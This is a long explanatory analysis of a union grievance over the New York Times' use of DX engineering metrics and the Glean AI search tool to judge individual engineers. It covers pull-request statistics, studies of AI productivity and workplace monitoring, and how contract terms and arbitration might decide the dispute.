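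The Times could probably settle much of this from its own records. Glean's full logs record the time of each chat, the user, the question and the complete answer, and a linked entry lists the documents cited. The company could compare those answers with the notices. A scrubbed log would lack the text and email address but would still show when a user with a particular ID number used the chat. If nothing matched, that would count against the claim about Glean, though a manager could still have used another chatbot. The notice's version history might also help, since a notice that appeared all at once probably came from somewhere else.

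Some of these records may not last. For installations that customers host themselves, Glean's *Monitoring and debugging access* lists a retention period of 270 days for search queries, so a query from May 1, 2026 would be deleted in late January 2027. It lists only 30 days for system logs containing personal details such as email addresses. Glean's *Admin Audit Logs* also gives a 30-day limit for audit logs, which cover requests to delete chats, unless the customer arranges a longer period. The Times has not said what settings it uses or whether it has kept the logs.

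### How Glean can be wrong about a person

Harnett also told Sato that Glean generates falsehoods and can lead users on "wild goose chases," but he did not say how often. A language model writes text that is likely to follow from the question and the passages it receives. Good passages keep its answer close to the facts, but if they are incomplete or ambiguous, it can produce a fluent answer that is wrong.

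The search may miss relevant material. Each user has to link their GitHub account to Glean, and Glean warns that no GitHub content appears in their results until they do. If Owen had skipped this step, Glean would have found none of Ruth's code. The model's answer might then be that she had spent the quarter mostly writing documents, with no sign that Owen's own settings had caused the gap.

The model can also misread the documents that the search returns. A planning document from January might name Ruth as the lead on a project that a colleague took over in February, and the model could attribute the colleague's work, or a delay, to her. The wording of a question also affects what the search returns. If Owen asks for examples of Ruth missing deadlines, the search will favor passages about late work over the message in which he agreed to an extension. More capable models misread and invent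 less, but they cannot consider documents they were not given.

Opening the links in Glean's answers can help catch these errors. GitLab tells staff to open the cited sources before using an answer in legal, security or policy decisions. A disciplinary notice deserves at least as much care, but a manager who copies an answer into one may leave out the links.

People who get a wrong answer from an ordinary search usually discover it. An engineer looking for a test system's instructions, for example, follows the link, finds an outdated page and loses ten minutes. A wrong answer in a disciplinary file harms an employee who hasn't seen the question or the sources, and later managers may treat the file as fact. Explain Analyze warns that using AI for reviews without checking its work risks "a confidently wrong review of a real person."

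An employee can rebut a specific error with the right document, but a general criticism based on missing records is harder to answer. If a notice said that Ruth had collaborated little with colleagues, she would have to prove that the calls in February took place and that they mattered, perhaps by asking the new colleague to vouch for her.

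## Whether output counts measure an engineer's work

Harnett argues that DX's figures give a skewed picture because engineering takes judgment and problem-solving. He says the number of pull requests someone merges does not track the quality of their work or the number of features they deliver. In his view, a benchmark is therefore misleading when applied to one person, and it becomes "a de facto quota" when managers use it in discipline. In the NewsGuild of New York's announcement, he compares this to "an arbitrary story quota for journalists."

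### What a pull request leaves out

A count of merged pull requests misses design work, meetings, mentoring and reviews of other people's code. In a 2026 report on AI and engineering speed, DX put coding at only about 16% of a developer's day. In its instructions for rating individuals, DX compares code reviews to assists in basketball and says they are as important as writing code.

A simple count can measure work that takes judgment. Chess takes a great deal of judgment, and wins and losses measure how well someone plays because winning is the purpose of the game. Merging pull requests is not the purpose of engineering. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted together, and the engineer largely chooses its size.

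An engineer who writes 400 lines of code to let readers save recipes can submit them as one pull request, or as four by separating the database change, the server code, the button and the tests. The engineer might split the work to raise the count, or because colleagues find small changes easier to check.

Vendors of similar programs acknowledge the problem. GitKraken, which sells tools for developers, tells customers that a team merging one large pull request per developer per week may be just as effective as a team merging four small ones. Counts also depend on how a team releases code. Uplevel, another vendor, gives the example of a team that merges five pull requests into a test version of its software, then uses a sixth to move them all into the live version. The program counts six, so this team scores 20% higher than one that releases the same five changes directly.

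DX's TrueThroughput is meant to correct for differences in size, but the figure in Harnett's account is a plain count.

### What studies of developers have found

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Because the developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed.

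Active developers at the company averaged 21.2 pull requests per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI. In their main estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 at the level of use the company had reached by then, but the size of the effect varied considerably with the statistical method. They also call the company a near-best case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In DX's 2026 report, the median rise in its weighted measure of pull requests was under 8% from November 2024 to February 2026, while the use of AI tools grew by 65%.

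The researchers looked for signs that engineers had gamed the target and found little. Splitting work into more pull requests would have made each one smaller, but the median size grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and pull requests for new features grew slightly faster than the total. The count and the amount of feature work rose together at this company, which is evidence against the claim that the two are unrelated.

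However, a manager who watched only the count would have missed a large change in how the company checked its code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. A stable rate of reversals is only partly reassuring, because it misses defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues say that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes.

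The target also applied to the whole organization. An engineer who fears a personal warning has a stronger reason to split up changes than one whose company wants a better average, so the lack of splitting at this firm is weak evidence of what engineers would do if managers cited their individual counts in disciplinary meetings.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured AI's effect closer to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

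| What the developer produced | Increase with all three kinds of AI tool |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

In the four app marketplaces they examined, new apps became more common but people did not use new apps more in total.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide what to release and prepare the release, and AI had sped up those steps less. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. This means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If both matter equally at the start (an assumption made here for illustration), and human effort stays fixed, the output of a stage is

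Y = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of work arriving from the stage before and both X and Y start at 1. Doubling X raises Y by only 21%, and even unlimited X could not raise it by more than 26%.

These results support Harnett's distinction between pull requests and delivered features, but the data leave out most internal company software, which many engineers at large employers write. A release can also contain one new feature or twenty, so the gap between 150% and 30% does not measure wasted work.

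Harnett told Sato that the metrics do not correlate with quality or with the number of features an employee delivers, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Both studies estimate how output changes when developers adopt AI. Neither tests whether a company's best engineers are the ones with the most pull requests, which a manager would need to know before using the count to judge someone. The study by He and colleagues avoided comparing the raw output of developers who used AI with that of developers who did not, because the two groups already differed before anyone adopted the tools. A manager who compares one engineer's count with an industry figure makes a similar comparison without accounting for such differences.

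Their results also show that an engineer's assignment can affect their output count. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An engineer who maintains an old system may therefore fall behind the rising industry benchmark while working just as well.

### One pull request a week

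In Harnett's example, a count of one pull request a week is 25% below the industry standard. Taken literally, that implies a standard of 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33 a week. The figures may be only an illustration, since he left the period vague ("per week, per whatever," as Sato quotes him).

The source of such a standard is unclear. In a podcast episode about its 2024 benchmarks, DX gave a median of 3.5 a week, which would put this engineer 71% below. LinearB's *2025 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2025), from a competing vendor, rates 0.75 to 1.34 a week as "fair," 1.35 to 2.25 as "good" and anything higher as "elite." On that scale, one a week and 1.33 a week are both "fair," and DX's median engineer would be "elite." At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average was about five a week even before the target. A custom comparison group could explain the lower standard.

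DX's benchmarks have another limitation when managers apply them to individuals. Noda, DX's chief executive, explained in the same episode that the data are averages for whole organizations. These averages vary less than individual engineers' output, because high and low output within a company offset each other. An engineer 25% below the median may therefore be ordinary, even though a company that far below it may be unusual.

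Chance matters too. Over eight weeks, the engineer in the example merges 8 pull requests, against an expected 10.7. Suppose another engineer really does work at the standard rate, and the pull requests arrive at random. The number merged in eight weeks then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counting independent events, with a mean λ of 10.7. The chance of 8 or fewer is

P(X ≤ 8) = Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, summed from k = 0 to k = 8,

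which comes to about 26%. In a team of eight engineers who all work at exactly the standard rate, about two would be expected to look this far behind in any given eight weeks.

| Period | Merged at one a week | Expected at 1.33 a week | Chance of a count this low or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 | 1.3 | 62% |
| 8 weeks | 8 | 10.7 | 26% |
| 26 weeks | 26 | 34.7 | 8% |
| 52 weeks | 52 | 69.3 | 2% |

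This illustration uses no data from the Times. Real pull requests often come in bursts rather than at random, when someone finishes a large project, so low counts over a short period are more common than the model predicts. Counts would vary less for an engineer who submits work on a steady schedule. A single week of vacation would account for half of the shortfall of 2.7.

The table also gives managers some support. Over a year, a count 25% below the standard is hard to explain by chance. But it does not establish poor performance, because the engineer may submit larger changes, spend more time on reviews, or work on older code. The engineer could also reach the standard without writing any more code, by splitting three of the eight pull requests in two to bring the total to 11.

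### What managers can learn from a count

A very low count is more informative. Under the same assumptions, someone working at the standard rate would merge two or fewer pull requests in only about one of every 600 eight-week periods. A manager who saw that number would have good reason to ask why, though the cause might be an illness, a long design project or a problem elsewhere in the company.

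Review delays are one such problem, and the case for metrics is strong here. At the company He and colleagues studied, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive human review took at least 114 hours from start to finish at the peak, up from about 63 before AI use surged. Fu reports that DX also found slower review across most groups of companies in its 2026 benchmarks. An engineer may not want to complain about slow colleagues, but data on waiting times would show a manager where the work is stuck. The timing of each step is more useful for this than the total.

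Counts can also correct a manager's bias. A manager might rate a confident speaker above a quiet colleague who works from another city. If records show that the quiet colleague merged as many changes of similar difficulty and reviewed twice as many, the manager has to reconsider. Removing all data from evaluations would leave employees more exposed to favoritism, and such data could help some Tech Guild members.

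In all these cases, the number is used to start an inquiry or test an opinion. That does not require a fixed minimum, and finding delays does not require ranking individuals. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, says its engineering leaders never use such metrics to evaluate individuals and that it breaks the figures down no further than the team. The blog Irrational Exuberance makes a similar distinction, seeing little point in a goal of raising pull requests per engineer by 10% in half a year but finding comparisons between companies useful.

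### When a benchmark becomes a quota

A benchmark is a figure for comparison, such as the median at similar companies. Falling below it has no consequence in itself. A target is a figure that someone is trying to reach, and missing it may lead to a conversation or a change of plan. A quota here means a minimum that a person must meet to avoid a penalty. Employers usually announce quotas. A de facto quota is one that managers enforce even though nobody has announced it.

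The same 1.33 pull requests a week could be any of these. Whether it is a quota depends on what happens to engineers who fall short. If managers warn engineers for low counts when their work is otherwise good, Harnett's phrase is accurate. If many engineers fall below the number and hear nothing about it, it is not a minimum, even if it comes up in some disciplinary meetings.

Harnett says that "people in disciplinary situations" are hearing the figures, so managers may have already begun the process for other reasons, such as missed deadlines, and added the figures as support. In that case the benchmark would be evidence, possibly poor evidence, but not yet a quota. The Times could test this by comparing the output counts of engineers it disciplined with those of engineers it did not. Neither side has published such a comparison, so the claim of a de facto quota is unproven.

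Even without a quota, engineers may act as if there were one. Someone who learns that a manager read a colleague's count aloud will probably start watching their own. Under what economists and managers often call Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Datadog gives the example of developers who split up their work to produce more pull requests, and warns that people whose output a company tracks may spend too much time on whatever appears on the dashboard. DX likewise cautions that measures of speed, used in isolation, often lead to fear and counterproductive behavior. This hurts the employer too, because an engineer who needs one more pull request by Friday has a reason to fix a typo and put off a difficult bug or a colleague's question.

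Harnett's comparison with journalism is apt here. A reporter who has to file five stories a week will avoid an investigation that takes three months. If anything, a pull request count is a weaker measure than a story count, because a story is a finished piece that readers can judge, while a pull request may be only a small step toward something they will see. The comparison fails if the Times uses the count as one piece of evidence among several, as an editor might mention a reporter's output in a review without setting a quota.

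### Counting the use of AI

Harnett warned that counting AI use distracts people from good work, and this has happened before at several large technology companies. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, an engineer at Meta built a leaderboard that ranked employees by the number of tokens they used. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the leaderboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that some employees had left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. At the price Fortune used, the top user's tokens alone could have cost more than $1.4 million.

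Amazon employees also reportedly ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard, although Fortune noted that it was unclear whether a high rank brought much more than recognition. Both companies soon dropped the tracking. According to Fortune, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI." These cases support Harnett's prediction and suggest that a visible ranking can distort behavior even without a threat of discipline.

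Meta and Uber may not be typical. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), analysts who spoke with more than 50 business customers, consider the reports about the two companies overstated and attribute the waste to poor incentives that they did not find elsewhere. Limits on use can invite gaming too. The analysts found that many companies now limit spending on AI, and that some employees respond by shifting work to tools that do not use up their allowance.

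Employers have a legitimate reason to track AI use. DORA, a research program on software delivery, acknowledges that leaderboards can encourage hesitant developers to try the tools, though it recommends that companies move past them. A study by He and colleagues found that developers' output kept growing as they gained experience with AI, so early encouragement might raise output later. But the researchers warn that heavy use may be as much a result of high productivity as a cause of it. Spending on the main AI tool also rose much faster than output, and the cost per pull request increased more than tenfold in nine months, so a manager who rewarded token use would have been rewarding higher spending.

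### What monitoring does to employees

Research on electronic monitoring gives employers little reason to expect people to work better under observation, a benefit that might make even an inaccurate measure worth having. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

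| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behavior | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Counterproductive behavior includes wasting time and breaking the organization's rules, which monitoring is often supposed to prevent.

These effects are small. Monitoring statistically accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress (the square of the correlation), which is too little to suggest that a dashboard makes most people miserable. But average performance did not improve, which undercuts the main business reason for monitoring.

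The findings on targets are closer to the Tech Guild's complaint. When monitoring came with performance targets, its correlation with job satisfaction was −0.25, compared with −0.08 without them. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is uncertain, and performance was no better with targets. Feedback from the monitoring system was correlated with lower satisfaction (−0.31) and more stress (0.27). Constant access to their own scores may therefore not make engineers feel better about being measured.

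Openness about the monitoring itself appears to help. An early version of another meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), found that employees had more positive attitudes when organizations monitored transparently and less invasively. This fits Harnett's account, in which much of the anger comes from managers introducing a program for one purpose and then using it for another.

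Other studies have found benefits. *The Invisible Eye?* reports two field studies in which employees scored better on call quality when assessments were closer together. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, collected data from 223 employees in China at two points in time. They linked monitoring to better performance, whether its purpose was to develop employees or to prevent misconduct, partly because monitored employees had more confidence in their abilities. This single, fairly small sample does not outweigh the meta-analysis, but it suggests that monitoring may help in some workplaces even though its average effect is zero.

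It is hard to know how well these findings apply to software engineers. Half of the studies Siegel and colleagues included date from 2009 or earlier, and they note that field research has concentrated on call centers, where work is standardized and easy to observe. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes. Laboratory studies found no link between monitoring and stress, while field studies found a correlation of 0.16, so short experiments may understate the strain of monitoring that continues for years. Many of the field studies also did not randomly assign people to monitoring, so it is hard to separate its effects from those of a strict employer or a stressful job.

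Engineers have more freedom than call-center workers to decide how to do their work. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a summary of research for employers, warns that surveillance can cancel the benefits of giving employees such freedom, including greater trust. If so, monitoring engineers could do more harm than the average effects suggest. But engineers already work with detailed public records of their code, so they may mind another dashboard less than other employees would, at least until a manager uses it against them.

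## Whether the contract forbids this use of the programs

To win the monitoring grievance, the union has to show that managers broke a promise in its agreement with the Times. Showing that a way of judging engineers is inaccurate and bad for morale is not enough. Neither side appears to have published the full agreement, so the public knows its terms only through the union's summaries, most of which the union wrote to celebrate the deal or attract support.

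### What the union has said about the terms

The most detailed summary of the contract dates from the tentative deal of December 2024. In it, the NewsGuild of New York (2024) listed just cause, guaranteed raises, and "process and transparency protections" for career growth and performance reviews. Sato's article is the only source for the clauses on privacy, monitoring and job descriptions.

| Subject | What the union has said | What remains unknown |
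|---|---|---|
| Privacy and monitoring | The contract has protections | Their wording, and whether they cover records of work |
| Job descriptions | The contract has protections | Whether they limit new performance standards |
| Performance reviews | Process and transparency | Whether managers must disclose the measures they use |
| Discipline | Just cause | Whether there are exceptions |
| Generative AI | The contract has protections and creates a committee to discuss the technology | Whether the protections go beyond the committee |
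| Management rights | Nothing | Whether the company reserved a right to monitor or evaluate staff |

The contract's just-cause protection may have exceptions. During the negotiations, the Times Tech Guild's *Who We Are* page listed "just cause with no exceptions" among the unit's demands. After the deal, the guild's *A legacy of labor* page stated that the contract guaranteed just cause before the company disciplined or fired anyone, without the words "no exceptions." The union may have just shortened the phrase. But some media contracts have allowed management to dismiss people for poor performance with no right to arbitration, and such an exception would remove much of the protection in a case about output figures.

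### A right to discuss AI

Only one of the contract's AI terms has any of its wording public. It sets up a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence." According to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, the committee must meet twice a year if the union requests it.

Suppose the committee meets in January and July, and managers start citing DX figures in disciplinary meetings in February. The union's members can object in July. Management has to attend and discuss the matter, but it keeps this promise even if it rejects every suggestion and carries on as before. If it refused to meet, the union could file a grievance and an arbitrator could order a meeting. A right of consent would stop managers from using the figures this way until the union agreed, and a ban would stop them unless both sides changed the contract.

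The committee also covers only generative AI, which includes Glean but not a simple count of pull requests. But if management told the committee that it would use a program only to study whole teams, the union could later use notes of that meeting as evidence.

Other unions have negotiated stronger terms. Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024) describes a contract for about 25 writers, design analysts and other staff who work on Google Help for the consulting company Accenture. The contract bars Accenture from monitoring their keystrokes or mouse movements, and management must consider the views on software tools that they give through a committee. Journalists at ABC News won the right to negotiate over AI's potential effects and to discuss AI twice a year, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights*.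 The Machinists union's *Protecting Worker Privacy* gives its negotiators a sample clause that allows data from electronic surveillance devices to be used only for safety and security, and expressly rules out discipline, productivity monitoring and employee evaluation.

At the other extreme, a contract for guards at Costa Security Services gives management the right to evaluate performance through "video surveillance equipment and electronic monitoring equipment." That wording comes from the *CBA Research Memo* (2026) by NLRB Research, a private website, not the agency. A language model wrote the memo, which carries a warning about possible errors, but its account of the Accenture ban matches Fortune's.

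The table shows how each kind of clause would apply to the practice Harnett describes if that clause were the only relevant one in the Times contract.

| Kind of clause | Example | Could a manager cite a pull-request count in discipline? |
|---|---|---|
| Management's right to monitor | Costa Security | Yes, though the union could challenge a related rule as unreasonable |
| Right to discuss | The Tech Guild's AI committee | Yes |
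| Duty to negotiate | ABC News | Probably, after bargaining in good faith, and without any bargaining if the clause covers only AI |
| Limit on how the employer uses data | The Machinists' sample clause | No, if DX counts as an electronic surveillance device |
| Ban on a method | Accenture | Yes, because a pull request is not a keystroke |

The Accenture ban is the strictest of these, but it would not protect a Times engineer whose manager read out a pull-request count. The Machinists' clause would help more because it restricts what the employer does with the data. The Times could still argue that DX is a reporting program that draws on ordinary work records, and that the clause was meant for cameras and trackers.

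It would not be surprising if the Tech Guild's monitoring clause required only notice. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,634 US union members in early 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. The most common kind required the employer to notify workers, and the least common gave workers the right to see the collected data. These figures describe what members believe about their contracts, and more than 40% did not know whether theirs had such a provision.

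The phrase "generative AI protections" on the Tech Guild's website also doesn't show whether the contract forbids this use. The strongest AI clauses that the national union promotes deal with AI that does its members' work. At The New Republic, for example, staff may use generative AI as a complementary tool but not as the main means of creating editorial work, and the company may not lay people off because of it. Those protections would not prevent a company from disciplining an engineer over a DX figure.

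### The union's argument

The union's description of the monitoring grievance implies an argument with three premises:

1. Managers used DX and Glean to monitor individual members of the Tech Guild.
2. The contract limits that kind of monitoring.
3. No exception or other clause in the contract allows it.

If all three are true, the Times broke the contract. The company has not publicly responded to any of them in detail, so the replies below are arguments that an employer in its position would probably make.

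To prove that managers monitored individuals through DX, the union could use disciplinary notices that quote a person's figures, testimony from people who attended the meetings, and records of who opened which reports. For Glean, it would need records of a manager's searches. The Times might reply that a manager who already had concerns about an engineer looked up one number, and that a single check is not monitoring. That reply would be plausible for one case, but much weaker if several managers had opened individual dashboards every week.

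If the contract limits such monitoring, the union's case depends on the exact wording, which the public has not seen. Three invented examples show why. A clause stating that "the Company shall not use electronic monitoring to evaluate employees" would give the union a strong case. If the clause said "the Company shall inform employees of electronic monitoring," the monitoring would be allowed and the dispute would be about notice. A clause protecting "the privacy of employees' personal communications" would almost certainly not cover a count of merged pull requests, but it might cover a Glean search through someone's email.

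The union could also argue, under the job description clause, that a minimum number of pull requests is a new duty that appears in nobody's job description. The Times would probably answer that writing and merging code was always part of an engineer's job and that DX only measures it. The union would then have to show that managers enforced a minimum, which is harder than showing that they mentioned a number. The performance review terms could also help the union if they require managers to tell employees how they will be assessed, but the Times could say that a disciplinary meeting is not a performance review.

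Another part of the contract might allow the monitoring. Most union contracts have a management rights clause, which reserves to the employer rights such as directing staff and setting work standards. If the Times contract has one, the company will probably rely on it. Arbitrators usually give a specific clause priority over a general one, so a clear limit on monitoring would prevail over a broad right to manage, but a vague promise to respect privacy might not. The contract could also make exceptions for security or for investigations of misconduct, and the union would then have to show that slow output is neither a security matter nor misconduct.

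The Times could also object that the union complained too late. Grievance procedures usually set a deadline, often within weeks of when the union knew or should have known of the problem. If individual DX figures were visible from the day the company introduced the program, the Times could argue that the deadline passed long ago. The union's best answer is that it is complaining about the later use of those figures against individuals, so the date of the first meeting where that happened would be important.

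### How an arbitrator would decide

An arbitrator starts with the contract's wording. If it is clear, the arbitrator applies it, even if the result seems unwise. If it can reasonably be read in two ways, the arbitrator looks for evidence of what the two sides intended.

One source of evidence is bargaining history, which includes earlier drafts, session notes and negotiators' testimony. Suppose that in 2023 the union had proposed a ban on using software metrics in discipline, then dropped it to get a deal. The Times could argue that the union was trying to win in arbitration what it had given up in bargaining. If management had instead assured the union during the talks that an existing clause covered such metrics, the bargaining history would help the union. More than two years of negotiations should have produced plenty of this evidence.

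The other main source is past practice, meaning how the two sides have behaved over time. If managers had openly cited output figures for years without objection, an arbitrator might conclude that both sides accepted the practice. A first contract has little such history, but the Times could point to what managers did before the union existed, such as looking at engineers' code on GitHub. The union could reply that reading someone's code is different from comparing that person with an industry benchmark.

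Some writing about arbitration favors the company. *Surveillance and the labor arbitration process*, a paper from the National Academy of Arbitrators, uses categories from Alan Westin's 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom* to compare ways of watching employees. It condemns lie detectors and personality tests as invasive and unreliable, and treats secretly intercepted conversations as arguably inadmissible. It finds direct or remote observation of the workplace the least problematic. Accurate records can clear employees as well as incriminate them, and a comment on the paper goes further than the paper itself, arguing that proper surveillance serves due process at work.

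DX fits the category of observation best, because it counts work that engineers knowingly submit. Glean is harder to classify because it does not secretly intercept conversations but can retrieve messages and drafts that their writers did not intend as evidence. These categories also come from a period when remote observation usually meant a camera, and a supervisor watching a screen in 1967 did not get a weekly ranking of the workers on it. No award about DX or Glean has become public, and an earlier award between other parties would not normally bind an arbitrator.

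A union that claims an employer broke a contract term normally has to prove it, but when an employee challenges discipline, the employer normally has to prove just cause. If the evidence about an engineer's DX figures were evenly balanced, the union would therefore lose a grievance over monitoring, and the company would lose a grievance over the engineer's discipline.

The union is at a disadvantage on the monitoring claim because the Times holds most of the records. Arbitrators can partly correct for this. If a company has no good reason for refusing to produce relevant records, an arbitrator may infer that the records would have hurt its case.

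### A warning over a DX figure

An engineer could use a just-cause clause to overturn discipline even if the contract let managers monitor everyone. In an invented example, Lena, a software engineer at another company, receives a written warning in June. The only stated reason is that she merged 8 pull requests in eight weeks, 25% below the industry standard. Her contract requires just cause for discipline and doesn't limit monitoring.

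Many arbitrators assess discipline with seven questions that the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty set out in the 1960s, although some treat them as a guide rather than a checklist. The table applies them to Lena.

| Question | Lena's case |
|---|---|
| Did the employee know that the conduct could lead to discipline? | No. Management had described DX as a way to find delays |
| Was the rule or order reasonable? | Doubtful. Nobody explained which companies the standard came from |
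| Did the employer investigate before acting? | No. Her manager looked only at the dashboard |
| Was the investigation fair? | No. Nobody asked for her explanation |
| Was there substantial proof? | The count is correct, but she had spent three weeks on one large change |
| Did the employer treat others the same way? | No. Nine of the 30 engineers in her department were below the standard, and only she got a warning |
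| Did the penalty fit the offense and the employee's record? | Doubtful. She had five years without a complaint |

The company would probably lose even if DX had counted every pull request correctly. It has to prove that Lena performed badly and had fair notice of the consequences, and an accurate count would prove only that she merged eight pull requests. The arbitrator could remove the warning without deciding whether DX is a form of surveillance.

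With different facts, the company would probably win. Suppose managers announced in January that they would consider output along with deadlines and code quality. Lena then missed two release dates. In March her manager showed her the figures, asked what was wrong and offered help, and a colleague with similar problems went through the same steps. If the warning in June cited the missed dates as well as the count, an arbitrator would have little reason to overturn it. Arbitrators generally let employers set reasonable output standards and discipline people who repeatedly miss them. But the warning would rest mainly on the missed dates, and the company could have left the DX figure out.

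Suppose instead that the contract forbade managers to look at Lena's individual figures, but she had missed the same two dates. Some arbitrators would refuse to consider the DX figures because the company had broken the contract to get them, and others would admit them. Either way, the company could still defend the warning with the missed dates alone. Winning the monitoring grievance would therefore not automatically clear everyone whose manager had cited DX.

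Just cause also applies only to discipline and dismissal, according to the union's summary. The NewsGuild of New York reported that the Tech Guild's contract allows discretionary pay on top of the guaranteed raises. If a manager gave an engineer a smaller discretionary raise because of a low DX count, that might not count as discipline. If it didn't, the union would have to rely on the terms covering performance reviews or pay, whose wording is unknown.

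The NewsGuild of New York has not announced a grievance over any individual's discipline. It may have filed some privately, since employees often don't want their disciplinary records in the news. If it has not filed any, the engineers Harnett describes might have to bring their own cases within the contract's deadlines to use the just cause argument.

### What an arbitrator could order

If the union won the monitoring grievance, the arbitrator could declare that the Times had broken the contract and order it to stop the monitoring. A narrow order could bar managers from using individual DX figures in discipline while still allowing team reports. DX's privacy settings would make such an order fairly easy to carry out. Compliance with an order about Glean would be harder to check, since managers could keep using it for other searches.

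If the grievances and the contract allow it, the arbitrator could also order the company to remedy harm already done, for example by removing DX figures from personnel files or reconsidering discipline that relied on them. When a union successfully challenges a worker's dismissal, the usual remedy is reinstatement with back pay. Arbitrators rarely award money for an invasion of privacy itself or to punish an employer.

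An arbitrator's job is to apply the contract, and many contracts expressly forbid the arbitrator to add to it. If the Tech Guild's agreement gives the union only a right to discuss AI, an arbitrator could not require the Times to get the union's consent to its use. The union would have to bargain for that requirement, and its three-year contract, ratified in December 2024, should come up for renewal around the end of 2027.

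Whichever side lost in arbitration would have little chance of overturning the award in court. In *United Steelworkers v. Enterprise Wheel & Car Corp.* (1960), the Supreme Court held that judges should enforce an award that draws its essence from the contract, even if they would have read the contract differently. The choice of arbitrator, which the two sides usually make together, could therefore matter a great deal if the wording on privacy and monitoring is vague.

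## Whether the union had to be told first

An arbitrator could find that the contract allows managers to use DX figures and still rule that the Times broke it by failing to tell the union. In its May announcement, the NewsGuild of New York accused the company of both the monitoring and a "failure to notify the union." The union did not say whether the two grievances cover one accusation each. The notice claim may be easier to prove, because the union would need to show only that the contract required notice and that the Times gave none, not what managers did with Glean or how many engineers heard their DX figures in a meeting.

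### Four kinds of notice

People use the word "notice" for several different things:

- A general announcement tells staff that the company is introducing a program.
- Individual notice tells each employee that the employer will monitor them.
- Union notice tells the union about a planned change while it still has time to respond.
- Bargaining means that the company negotiates with the union over the change before making it.

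The union can influence the decision only through bargaining. An employer that negotiates in good faith but reaches a deadlock can usually go ahead, unless the contract says otherwise.

Harnett says management announced DX and said its aim was to measure the company as a whole. The table shows how far that announcement would meet any duty to tell the union first if management made it in an email to every engineer and said nothing more to anyone.

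| What happened | Did staff know? | Did each employee know of individual monitoring? | Did the union get notice in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company installed DX to study teams | Yes | Only if the email mentioned individual records | Not as a union |
| Managers applied benchmarks to individuals | Not from the email | No | No |
| Managers cited the figures in discipline | Not from the email | Only those in the meetings, and too late | No |

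Nobody bargained at any stage in this example. The Times could reply that union officers read the same email, since many of them, like Harnett, are engineers at the company. That would be a reasonable answer to a complaint that the union had never heard of DX, but a poor one to a complaint about discipline, because an email about studying teams would not warn employees that managers would later quote their individual pull-request counts to them.

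Whether the later change of purpose created a new duty to notify the union depends on the contract's wording. If the company must give notice before "introducing" a program, it might not have to give notice when managers find another use for one it already has. The new use would count, however, if the contract requires notice before the company changes how it monitors or evaluates staff. The dates could also matter, because the contract took effect in December 2024 and could not have required notice of a program installed before then. Harnett places the change of purpose later, in the months before May 2026.

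### What the contract may require

The Tech Guild's notice clause is not public, and the two descriptions of it differ. Sato reports that the union relies on requirements to notify and bargain with employees, while the union's announcement refers to notifying the union. These may be loose descriptions of the same clause. But if the contract only requires notice to employees, an email to all engineers would largely satisfy it. The only AI wording NewsGuild has quoted, about the committee on generative AI, provides for discussion and does not mention advance notice.

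Other media unions have already fought over similar clauses, and Politico's journalists have won. Their union, the PEN Guild, represents staff at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. Its first contract, ratified in 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that "substantively materially impact job duties or could lead to layoffs," according to the union's description quoted in Press Gazette. The contract also requires human oversight of AI used in newsgathering.

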